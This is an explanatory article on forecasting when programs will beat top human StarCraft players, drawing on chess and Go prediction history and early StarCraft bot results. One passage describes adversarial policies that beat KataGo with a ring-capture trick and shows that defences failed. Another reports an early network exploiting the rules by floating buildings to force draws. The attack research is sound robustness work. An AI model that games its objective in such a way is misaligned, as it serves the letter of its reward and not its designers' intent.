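# Forecasting when machines will consistently beat top human players at real-time strategy games

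## Real-time strategy games and what a forecast about them must specify

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a video game in which players gather resources, build and fight simultaneously rather than in turns, and each player sees only part of the map. The best-known series is StarCraft. Blizzard Entertainment released the first game in 1998 and StarCraft II in 2010, and professionals compete in both for prize money. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. A few months later, machine-learning researchers were forecasting when a program would beat the best humans at StarCraft. Professional players and forecasting platforms have since given their own dates.

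A forecast date for real-time strategy games is harder to interpret than one for chess or Go, where it doesn't matter how fast a program can move a piece. In StarCraft, a player who gives commands faster and more precisely wins fights that a slower player with the same army would lose, and a program isn't limited by the speed of a human hand. The meaning of a forecast that a machine will "beat the best players" therefore depends on whether the machine may use that advantage freely.

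### From the first worker to the last battle

A competitive game is usually between two players. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and starts with a small base and a few workers. The races' units and buildings differ so much that a plan that works against one race may fail against another. The AI laboratory DeepMind and the company Blizzard opened the game to researchers with the paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), which breaks a win into four steps: gather resources, construct production buildings, build an army, and destroy all of the opponent's buildings. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour.

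In practice the steps overlap from the start. A worker costs minerals now and earns them back over the following minutes, so a player who builds many workers early is weak at first and rich later. A second base raises income further but gives the opponent another place to attack. Macro, or economy management, is the players' term for gathering, expanding and producing units over the whole game.

Under the "fog of war", players see little beyond the ground around their own units and buildings, so they have to send a unit across the map to learn what the opponent is building. A scout that arrives too late or looks in the wrong place may miss the one building that would have revealed a planned attack.

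When armies meet, players move and target individual units, pull damaged ones back, and concentrate fire on the most vulnerable enemy. They call this micro. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an essay on DeepMind's StarCraft II program, notes that a player with the smaller force can often come out ahead by controlling it better. Players must also manage their economy during the fight, and the screen shows only one part of the map at a time. In the human games that Vinyals and colleagues collected for the 2017 paper, moving the camera was the most frequent action, at 43% of all actions.

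The standard measure of a player's pace is actions per minute (APM), which counts all commands, including redundant ones. According to Vinyals and colleagues, humans typically make between 30 and 300 actions per minute, roughly increasing with skill, and professionals often spike above 500. These peaks somewhat overstate players' speed. Korzekwa examined a ten-second burst at 600 APM by Serral, then a top player, and found long runs of the same command, which a player can issue by holding down one key. Effective actions per minute (EPM) leaves out redundant commands but still counts an easy keystroke the same as a perfectly aimed click. For comparing people with programs, control speed means the combination of action rate, reaction time and accuracy.

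Most competitive play takes place on the ladder, Blizzard's public matchmaking system, which pairs players of similar rating and adjusts their ratings after each game. Its top league, Grandmaster, holds about 200 players in each region.

### How large the problem is

A chess player chooses from a few dozen legal moves, a few dozen times in a game. For StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a player selects each action from about 10^8 possibilities, counting what one can do by pointing and clicking on a screen of modest resolution. Two years later, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, put the figure at about 10^26. The second estimate is larger because it is for a different interface, in which the program chooses in a single step a type of action, any subset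 of its units to carry it out, a target, and when to look at the game next. Neither number measures difficulty directly, since many of these choices have similar or identical effects, as the AlphaStar paper also notes.

The number of decisions is easier to interpret. At its faster setting, the game updates 22.4 times a second, or more than 13,000 times in ten minutes, and a player issues thousands of actions in about that time. Whether a player chose the right units to build in the opening minutes may not become clear until the armies fight. A program trained only on the final win or loss has to learn which of those thousands of actions contributed to it.

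In its first experiments, in 2017, DeepMind trained several neural networks on the full game against the easiest built-in opponent, and none learned to win even once. The most successful network trained only on the game's result often avoided defeat by flying its Terran buildings, which can lift off the ground, out of attack range until the 30-minute limit produced a draw.

Later programs relied heavily on self-play, training in which a program improves by playing against copies or past versions of itself. Self-play has a known weakness in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. A program can therefore keep learning to beat its latest opponent while only cycling through the same strategies. When the AlphaStar team tabulated results among its own Protoss agents, it found around 3,000,000 such cycles that involved at least one exploiter, an agent meant to find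 weaknesses in the others. It found about 200 among the main agents alone.

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating a game's complexity from five quantities: how much the players can observe, the number of possible states, the number of possible actions, how rarely feedback arrives, and how many agents take part. Leaving out speed of execution is reasonable when measuring how hard a game is to learn, but speed is the one respect in which a machine starts ahead. If nobody limits the machine's speed, a forecaster who reasons only from the game's complexity will tend to predict its success too late.

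### What "beating the best players" leaves open

The most careful early wording comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. It defines the task as winning at least half of all games against "the best human Starcraft 2 players", with "a video of the screen" as the program's input. This definition is more precise than most statements on the subject, but it still covers only some of what a forecast must specify.

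"The best human players" could mean the world champion, the top ten, or professionals in general, and the difference is large. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 active players on the European ladder, but the remaining 0.2% is about 180 people, including everyone a fan would call the best. The survey doesn't mention maps or races. A program that has mastered only Protoss against Protoss on one map has learned one of the nine matchups that a player of all three races must handle, and the ladder also rotates its maps.

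The survey requires the program to play from a video of the screen, which is what a human sees, so the program must first recognise the units in the picture. The game can also supply "feature layers", simplified pictures that each show one property, such as who owns a unit. The raw interface is further from human play. It has no camera and gives the program a list of every visible unit with its position and health. The fog of war remains, but the program takes in every visible unit on the map at once and can command any of them without first selecting it. Vinyals and colleagues write that this counts as "cheating" in comparisons with humans. A camera interface, which makes the program move a limited view around the map, lies between the raw interface and human play. AlphaStar used one on the ladder, but it still received lists of units and never a picture. Korzekwa therefore judged in September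 2019 that the survey forecast had not yet resolved, regardless of what AlphaStar had won by then. The survey's wording does not make clear whether a program may learn from other data during training if it plays from the video alone.

The survey sets no condition on control speed. A program that used only the information on the screen and issued ten thousand flawless commands a minute would satisfy it. Some respondents probably did not have such a program in mind, but it is hard to show which ones. A cap on average actions per minute (APM) lets a program save its commands for a decisive battle, while a cap over short windows leaves less room for that but does not limit accuracy or reaction time. The AlphaStar team set its limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees, and acknowledged that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between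 humans and computers.

A forecast must also specify whether a program has to beat the top players or whether it is enough that a laboratory could build one that would. AI Impacts asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. This spares respondents from guessing at corporate priorities, but it makes the forecast difficult to score. If a laboratory loses interest in StarCraft, there is no match to judge by, and the judge has to estimate what it would have built. A forecast that a program will beat the champion by some date can instead fail because nobody tried.

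The form of the question also affects the answer. Some respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible; others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers to the survey's broadest question, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked for the number of years gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for the chance at 40 years gave a median of 30%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the published account of the survey, averages over both forms, including in its StarCraft figure of six years, from 24 respondents.

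Most predictions specify far less. Sixth Tone, a Chinese online magazine, reported that Zhou Hang, a former StarCraft II champion turned researcher at the AI company SenseTime, expected programs to be beating the best players in the world in about three years. The report didn't specify an interface, a speed limit or a number of games. Descriptions of past results can be just as vague. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) lists StarCraft among the games in which machines have shown play "of the highest level", and Li and colleagues call AlphaStar's performance superhuman. Korzekwa, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates superhuman play to 2018, based on a 5–0 result against one professional, but had left the survey's forecast open in 2019. These two judgments are consistent because they are about different questions, but anyone who scores forecasts has to choose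 between them.

### How many games "consistently" takes

Suppose a program wins each game against a given opponent with probability p, independently of the other games, and write q = 1 − p for the chance that it loses. To take a best-of-five match it needs three wins. It wins 3–0 with probability p^3. In a 3–1 win the single loss falls in one of the first three games, which gives 3p^3q. In a 3–2 win the two losses fall somewhere among the first four games, and there are six ways to place them, which gives 6p^3q^2. Added together:

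P(match) = p^3(1 + 3q + 6q^2)

A difference in ladder ratings can be converted into the same win probability, p. Vinyals and colleagues report that in Blizzard's model, when ratings are well established, a player who leads by d points wins with a probability of about Φ(d/568), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Chance of winning one game | Approximate rating lead | Wins a best-of-five | Wins five games out of five |
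|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 55% | 71 | 59% | 5% |
| 60% | 144 | 68% | 8% |
| 70% | 298 | 84% | 17% |
| 80% | 478 | 94% | 33% |
| 90% | 728 | 99% | 59% |

A single match victory is weak evidence that a program has a small edge. A program that wins 60% of its games would win just over two-thirds of its best-of-five matches, while one equal to its opponent would win half. An observer who initially thought per-game win rates of 50% and 60% equally likely should, after seeing the program win one match, put only 58% on the higher rate. If the program instead won five games out of five, that figure would be about 71%. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, as Plaat recounts, but a player of exactly equal strength would do at least that well over five games about 19% of the time. A hundred games would allow a much stronger test, since an equal player would win 60 or more of them only about 3%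 of the time.

The survey's threshold, "at least 50% of the time", requires only parity. Winning consistently ordinarily means winning clearly more than half of many games against opponents who are allowed to learn. The formula's assumption of a constant p does not hold against such opponents. Human professionals study replays, and the cycles that turn up in self-play are a reason to expect that a strong program may have some particular strategy it handles badly. AlphaStar played its ladder games under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions do not directly measure how far opponents could exploit the program under repeated play. For example, a program that won 80% of its games against newcomers and 40% against people who had studied it would win a best-of-five 94% of the time against the first group and 32% of the time against the second.

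## Chess and Go: what was predicted, when it happened and whether it held

Forecasters began predicting when machines would beat human champions almost sixty years before anyone surveyed researchers about StarCraft. Machines beat the chess and Go champions in public matches, so the predicted dates can be compared with the actual ones.

### Chess: early optimists and late sceptics

In November 1957 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He had written the address with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they based their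 forecast on programs that had begun to solve problems by heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search where no exact method exists. One had found proofs of mathematical theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could manage the rudiments of chess. They conceded that successful examples were "still very few". *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that programmers could not get a machine to follow all the rules of chess until 1958.

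The event was forecast to happen by 1967 but happened in 1997, after forty years instead of ten. In an email exchange published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the address's four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. The mathematician Richard Bellman had replied to the address in *Letter to the Editor---On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), advising would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions." He may not have been entirely serious, but the negative predictions of the following decades did turn out badly.

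The best-known chess prediction led to a bet. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, the AI researcher John McCarthy lost a game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, and told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not, and Donald Michie, the host, took half the bet. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that he was earning £895 a year and had easily beaten a program a few weeks before. Two more researchers joined later, including Seymour Papert, who had first wanted to bet on five years. Michie then raised his share, which brought the total to £1,250. Levy won the bet in Toronto in August 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½, with three wins, a draw and a loss according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

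Levy had also drawn a much stronger conclusion from the weakness of the early programs. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes his 1973 speculation that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, had scored 86% in 14 games against international masters and 50% in ten games against grandmasters. It had also beaten Levy himself 4–0 in 1989. In January 1988 a journalist asked world champion Garry Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied "No way", but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

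### Extending the rating line

Chess forecasters could use Elo ratings, which were better evidence than opinion. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%, and programs that play rated games are rated on the same scale as people. Hsu and colleagues explain that in the 1970s programmers noticed that a program's rating rose almost linearly with the depth of its search, by about 200 points for each additional ply (a move by one side).

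An extra ply is expensive. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so looking one ply further multiplies the number of positions by 38, or by about six with alpha-beta pruning, a technique that skips branches which cannot affect the choice of move. A machine that searches s times as fast therefore sees log s / log 6 plies further, and

rating gain ≈ 200 × log s / log 6

Doubling a computer's speed adds about 77 points to its rating. If speed doubles at regular intervals, ratings should rise along a straight line, and a forecaster can read off the year the line crosses the champion's rating.

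In 1986, Levy extrapolated from program ratings for 1967 to 1985 and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1994, three years too early. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, give this result from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn, along with a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship. The median answer was about 2000, and the mean, excluding those who answered "never", was 2005. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Thought's principal designer, said 1994, while Levy said 2014, despite his earlier extrapolation.

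The formula worked less well for a single large step. In 1990 Hsu's team expected its next machine to search more than a thousand times as fast and to play its first game in 1992, and thought the extra speed alone might make it stronger than any human in history. By the formula, a thousandfold speed-up should add about 770 points, which would have raised Deep Thought from 2552 to above 3300, when Kasparov was rated near 2800. The finished machine, IBM's Deep Blue, did not beat Kasparov until May 1997, and it searched about 200 million positions a second instead of a billion. The formula still gives a rating near 3200 at that speed. A player that far ahead of Kasparov would expect to score more than five points in six games, but Deep Blue scored 3½. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but extra depth was probably worth less at this level than among the weaker programs of the 1970s.

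Experience writing chess programs did not always make forecasts more accurate. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former computer champion Cray Blitz, predicted 2000 in the 1989 survey. In the 1993 discussion he moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020 because of a weakness he had been puzzling over for two years. A pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, but that no friendly pawn can defend, wins some games and loses others, and his program could not search deeply enough to tell which. The defect was real, but Hyatt inferred from it that programs would need better judgment before they could beat a world champion. A program needs only to outscore its opponent, which it can do despite such defects.

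Forecasts also depended on whether "defeat" meant winning a game or a match. Another contributor to the discussion, asked when a program would "defeat" the champion, predicted 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996, as forecast, and won a match in May 1997.

### Go: a plateau, then AlphaGo

After Deep Blue's win, many researchers turned to Go, which seemed certain to be too complex for brute force. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory and capture enemy stones. In July 1997 George Johnson reported in *The New York Times* that Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or longer.

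Comparing the arithmetic of search in chess and Go made this look reasonable. A Go position offers roughly 250 legal moves. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply at best multiplies the work by about the square root of the number of legal moves, which is six for chess and sixteen for Go. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, attributes the rise of chess programs chiefly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. The same increase deepens the search by nine plies in chess and by fewer than six in Go, where games are also much longer. A program must also score the positions where its search stops. Counting pieces gives a usable first estimate in chess, but nothing so simple works in Go.

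Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the scoring problem. The program plays many partly random games to the end from a given position and counts how many it wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well so far and searches them more deeply. Plaat, who had learned the older method of trying every move, describes being surprised when a search that deliberately skipped moves did much better.

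Progress in Go can be measured by handicap games, in which the weaker player places several stones on the board before play starts. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with nine stones, and in 2012 Zen beat one with four. A straight line through those two results reaches an even game in 2015. But in 2013 and 2014 the program Crazy Stone still took four stones when it beat professionals, and a line from 2008 to 2014 reaches an even game only around 2019. None of these professionals was a reigning champion, so beating the very best would have taken longer still. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and had helped to invent the search method, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, adding that he did not like to make predictions. According to Plaat, specialists generally expected grandmaster play to take at least ten years.

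In October 2015, about seventeen months after Coulom's estimate, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. Lee Sedol predicted that he would win his March match against the program 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 1–4. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. One network, trained on human games, suggested plausible moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250. Another, trained on games from self-play, estimated the winner directly from the position, giving Go the scoring function it had lacked. Part of this was visible in advance. In December 2014, a group that included members of the AlphaGo team described a network that picked the expert's move 55% of the time and, with no search at all, won 97% of its games against GNU Go, an older program. These results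 were a reason to shorten estimates based on handicap games.

The effort put into Go programs rose at the same time. Coulom had written Crazy Stone largely alone, as a university researcher, and other leading programs came from individuals or small groups. The paper on AlphaGo, by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), had twenty authors, and the team had the use of Google's computers. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Hardware during play can't account for the whole jump, since AlphaGo on a single machine with eight graphics chips won 494 of 495 games against other programs. But training the networks also took more computing power than hobbyists had. The handicap results up to 2014 measured what small teams could do with modest machines, and anyone extrapolating from them was assuming that nobody would suddenly spend much more.

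### How far out the forecasts were

| Forecast | Made | Date given | Date reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: program becomes chess champion | 1957 | by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy: program beats Levy | 1968 | by 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Levy's rating line: champion level in chess | 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Kasparov: program beats a grandmaster | 1988 | not before 2000 | 1988 | at least 11 years too late |
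| Survey median: program beats chess champion | 1989 | about 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Hyatt, revised: program beats chess champion | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13 to 23 years too late |
| Hut: program beats humans at Go | 1997 | about 2097 or later | 2016 | at least 81 years too late |
| Coulom: program beats top Go players | 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |

People remember the forecasts that missed badly, so the table exaggerates how wrong forecasters usually were, but the direction of the errors is still informative. When programs were poor and the method was new, experts predicted dates that were too early, because Simon and McCarthy could see that the approach worked in principle and underestimated the work left. Once programs played well, experts tended to predict dates that were too late, because strong players and programmers could name the programs' mistakes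 and took each one for a barrier. The median forecast in the 1989 survey was more accurate than most of the individual ones, which is a good reason to prefer a median to a famous person's forecast.

In chess, extrapolating ratings gave a date within three years of the correct one. Programs were known to improve because faster computers let them search more deeply, and their method hardly changed for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten years of ordinary progress in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008 and partly reflected new test hardware. In Go, the method changed twice in ten years. A line fitted to ratings during the plateau gave too late a date, and no one could have predicted the second change from the ratings.

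Forecasts that reasoned from chess to Go were too late by the widest margin. They correctly predicted that chess methods would fail at Go, but many people concluded that no method would work for a very long time. Comparing the games' branching factors showed how hard Go was for one particular algorithm. After 2016, forecasters used analogy to predict fast progress instead, expecting AI to improve at StarCraft as quickly as AlphaGo had at Go.

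### Whether the milestones held

Deep Blue's victory did not settle who was stronger. Levy (1997) placed the machine among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, and IBM never gave Kasparov a rematch. Three matches between leading humans and commercially available programs were drawn in 2002 and 2003, and programs on ordinary computers did not win decisively until 2005 and 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* also gives 2006 as the year the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating. Forecasts of when a machine would "win a match" and when machines would "be reliably better" could therefore have differed by nine years and both been correct.

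In Go, the second condition seemed to be met almost as soon as the first. Between the Lee and Ke matches, a new version of AlphaGo played sixty fast games online against professionals and won them all. DeepMind then retired it, so nobody could look for its weaknesses over hundreds of games. People instead tested its successors this way, above all KataGo, a freely available program that learned by self-play.

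In November 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, described an attacking program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. A later version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well by ordinary standards. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses a large part of the board at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

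The flaw has been hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions of the dangerous kind to its training. The researchers built the second by alternating rounds of attack and retraining, and the third by replacing the usual network with one of a different design. Each gave some protection against the known attack, but in the main tests newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with variations on the ring.

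Strong Go programs beat every human who plays normally, but they have lost heavily to an amateur who prepared an unusual way of playing against them. If consistent winning includes beating people who have studied the program, the versions of KataGo that the researchers tested had not achieved it, more than six years after AlphaGo beat Lee.

The professional Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo in a three-game series in Seoul from 17 to 21 July 2026, but he started each game with two extra stones on the board. PC Gamer's headline on 5 September, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out this handicap.

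International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the other conditions. Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to make every move within 20 seconds. KataGo estimated that the two stones were worth about 18.5 points and that, before the first move, Shin had a 99% chance of winning. The 99% figure assumes that both sides play at roughly KataGo's level, so it guarantees little for a human. Shin lost the first game after 245 moves, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

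None of the published accounts describes Shin using the ring attack. In the second game, he chose a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo less room to create complications, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. In practice games, he had never beaten an engine of similar strength with the same two-stone handicap.

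Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that before the series, Shin put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%. If he meant each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three was only about 3%, so the estimate was probably too low. Many experts had also said that a single win would count as a success. This time they underestimated the human player. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the commentator Park Jung-sang credits ten years of training with AI for the improvement in human play.

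The same newspaper quotes analysts who thought that even six stones might be necessary, and Chosun Online reports an estimate that the 2016 AlphaGo would need three stones to play KataGo on level terms. If two stones are enough for Shin, he may now be stronger than the program that beat Lee, although handicaps between different pairs of players are not exactly comparable and three games are very few. Shin said afterwards that he could not claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones. He had said before the first game that winning without them was currently impossible.

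## StarCraft programs with unlimited control speed, 1998 to 2017

Forecasters could extrapolate from decades of rated games between chess programs and people. They had much less data for StarCraft, because its programs mostly played one another and, until 2017, played strong humans in only a handful of public games. Nobody limited the programs' control speed in those games, so the results are the earliest evidence of how much a program can achieve through speed alone.

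### How the programs worked

StarCraft came with a computer opponent in 1998, but it was a poor test of machine play because, as Korzekwa notes, it received real-time information about the other player that the game normally hides. Researchers had no good way to connect their own programs to the game until 2009, when a group of enthusiasts released the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI), named after the game's expansion. A program that uses BWAPI reads the data on its units directly from the game and sends commands back without using a screen, mouse or camera. The game advances 24 times a second, so the program can act every 42 milliseconds. Ben Weber, a student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first tournament for such programs in 2010, and it became an annual event.

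*A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, describes how the leading entrants of the first three years worked. Nearly all divided the game among separate modules. At the top level, a script usually fixed the build order, the sequence of buildings at the start of a game that largely determines the strategy. Some programs instead used a finite-state machine, a list of modes, such as gathering, attacking or repairing, with written conditions for switching between them.

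Lower modules handled the fighting. Many used potential fields, in which targets attract a unit, dangers repel it, and the unit moves in the direction of the combined pull. The calculation is quick but doesn't look ahead, so a unit can get stuck where the forces balance. For small fights, researchers adapted the alpha-beta search of chess programs to simultaneous moves and to actions that take time. The adapted search could handle up to eight units on each side. A player may control 200 units in a full game, far too many for this kind of search, so the programs followed a programmer's plan for large problems.

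From 2012, programs could save their results between tournament games, and the best ones used those results to choose a prepared strategy that had worked against a given opponent. They rarely changed plan during a game. Ontañón and colleagues classified the openings used in the 2011 and 2012 tournaments and found that the top three programs hardly varied theirs by opponent. Some programs also beat each other in a cycle. Over 30 rounds in 2011, Skynet won 26 of its games against UAlbertaBot, which won 29 of its own against AIUR, yet AIUR took 19 games from Skynet. A new program could take first place with one fixed strategy if no other program had a counter to it.

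A program could therefore rise in the tournament rankings without getting closer to the level of the best humans. The survey gives one comparison with human players, using ranks from iCCup, an unofficial StarCraft ladder. The best programs ranked between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+.

The methods changed slowly. David Churchill, who had organised the main tournament since 2011, told CNRS News in October 2017 that no one had yet used deep learning in these competitions. Oriol Vinyals, who helped with the program that won in 2010 and later co-led DeepMind's AlphaStar project, told Scientific American that he had considered relying on machine learning back then, but that it was too early.

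### Superhuman control in single battles

The 2010 winner was the Berkeley Overmind, by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. Writing good control code for even one type of unit took a lot of work, so the team looked for the type that would gain most from computer control. It chose the mutalisk, a fast flying unit of the Zerg race that can attack while moving without penalty.

Human players usually stack their mutalisks in a tight clump, which makes it hard for an opponent to pick out the weak ones. According to the organisers' report, EIS's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), the Berkeley team found that some of the clumped mutalisks don't fire. A clump is also an easy target for attacks that damage everything in an area. The Overmind kept its mutalisks constantly moving and steered each one with potential fields. To set the strength of the fields, the team built a map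 on which the program repeatedly fought the same kinds of battle with different settings, and kept the settings that worked best.

Vinyals, once ranked among the top 16 players in Europe, was the team's sparring partner. *Skynet meets the Swarm*, an Ars Technica article by a member of the team, describes the Overmind's first win against him, after dozens of test matches. Vinyals moved his anti-aircraft walkers slightly out of position for a few seconds, and the mutalisks flew through the gap and killed his workers. His economy never recovered. This was a single game, and a commenter in *Starcraft AI Competition*, a LessWrong discussion of the article, links to a post in which the losing player explained that he had not been playing seriously.

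The Overmind's programmers entered a different program in the 2011 tournament, and it finished seventh. After the tournament, they and others recognised that an early rush, an attack with the first few cheap units, beat the 2010 strategy quite easily, because the game ended before The Overmind had built any mutalisks to control.

In 2011 two StarCraft II players presented a set of unit-control scripts called Automaton 2000 in a forum post, *Automaton 2000 micro bot*. One script controlled 100 zerglings, small and fast units that fight at close range, against 20 siege tanks. A tank's shell does splash damage, which also hurts units near its target, so a dense swarm normally loses many zerglings to each shot. Tanks fire at the closest enemy, so the script could predict which zergling a tank would hit. As soon as the tank began to aim, the script moved the other zerglings away from the target,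 and most of the splash damage was wasted. The zerglings destroyed all 20 tanks, and 19 zerglings survived.

This took about 8,000 APM, or 133 commands a second. With all 100 zerglings alive, that is about 1.3 commands per second for each. A second script split up 20 marines under attack from 40 banelings, units that explode on contact, and lost no marines. Its speed was measured at about 15,000 APM. Attempts to control the units by hand reportedly "failed horribly".

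These battles show how much perfect control can add to a fight under favourable conditions. Nobody was commanding the tanks, and the scripts ran only in the game's map editor, with the armies already in place. Automaton 2000 didn't have to manage an economy or scout an opponent, so its results don't show how often such control would decide a whole game.

### Complete programs against strong humans

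The tournament organisers arranged exhibition games between the best programs and good human players. In 2010 a player known as =DoGo=, who had competed in the 2001 World Cyber Games, beat the top programs. Less experienced players "were not as successful", according to Slashdot's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010).

The next year's winner, Skynet, had won 89% of its tournament games. It lost a best-of-three match 2–0 to Vinyals, who had been out of practice for a few years. Ontañón and colleagues describe both games. In the first, Vinyals built a second base early, and Skynet attacked at once with a few zealots, basic soldiers of the Protoss race. This happened to be the best possible reply, and it nearly won the game. But Skynet then sent its zealots in one at a time, which gave Vinyals time to recover and build mutalisks, and Skynet didn't have enough air defences to stop them.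 In the second game, Skynet's ranged units killed Vinyals's marines, then started shooting at his harmless medics while his tanks kept firing.

Skynet won the tournament again in 2012 and played Mike Lange, known as Bakuryu, one of the best Zerg players outside Korea. Lange won both games. In the first, he ran a few zerglings around inside Skynet's base, and Skynet's zealots and half its workers chased them without catching any. Lange used the time to build a second base and then destroyed Skynet's army with mutalisks. In the second, he kept Skynet in its base until it attacked a heavily defended position and lost its army almost immediately.

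In *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, Čertický, Churchill and colleagues suggest why a program might keep sending its army after a single zergling. The program may correctly calculate that its army would win the fight, but it cannot recognise that the fight will never happen and that the human is playing for time. An expert would notice this within moments and stop chasing.

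The programs improved over the following years. Čertický and colleagues report that older entrants, which the organisers kept in the tournaments as benchmarks, did worse each year, and that the newer programs had plans for the middle and late game. But they rated the strongest programs of 2017 at an amateur human level.

On 31 October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul matched several of these programs against Song Byung-gu, a 29-year-old professional who had won the World Cyber Games in 2007. According to press reports, Song won all four games, beating ZZZKBot from Australia, tscmoo from Norway, CherryPi from Facebook's AI laboratory, and the university's own MJBot. Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* (2017), which reprints part of a report from MIT Technology Review, gives his total playing time as under 27 minutes. The shortest game took four and a half minutes and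 the longest about ten and a half. Čertický and colleagues, one of whom led the MJBot team, count only three programs and leave out CherryPi, but they also report that Song won every game.

At one point the Norwegian program issued 19,000 actions per minute, while most professionals can't manage more than a few hundred. The game updates 24 times a second, so the program was issuing about 13 commands per update, and many of them were probably redundant. Even if only a tenth had any effect, the program was still acting several times as fast as a professional.

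Song told Lee (2017), in *AI still has long way to go*, that the programs' playing styles were "structured and stereotyped" and that their combat decisions had flaws. MJBot impressed him more than he had expected, because it prepared for his attacks and formed up its troops systematically. But Kim Kyung-joong, who led its development, said that MJBot could only carry out orders prepared in advance, not make decisions in real time, and that it had lost most of its practice games against 20 human players.

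Two amateurs also played at the event and did much worse than Song. Čertický and colleagues report that a novice lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo, and beat MJBot only because a programming bug kept MJBot from finishing the game. A middle-level player lost to all three programs. Speed may have helped the programs in these games, but so may their strategies. ZZZKBot relied on four simple rushes, and a novice who has never learned to defend against a rush can lose to one even when the opponent controls its units slowly.

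### What speed could not make up for

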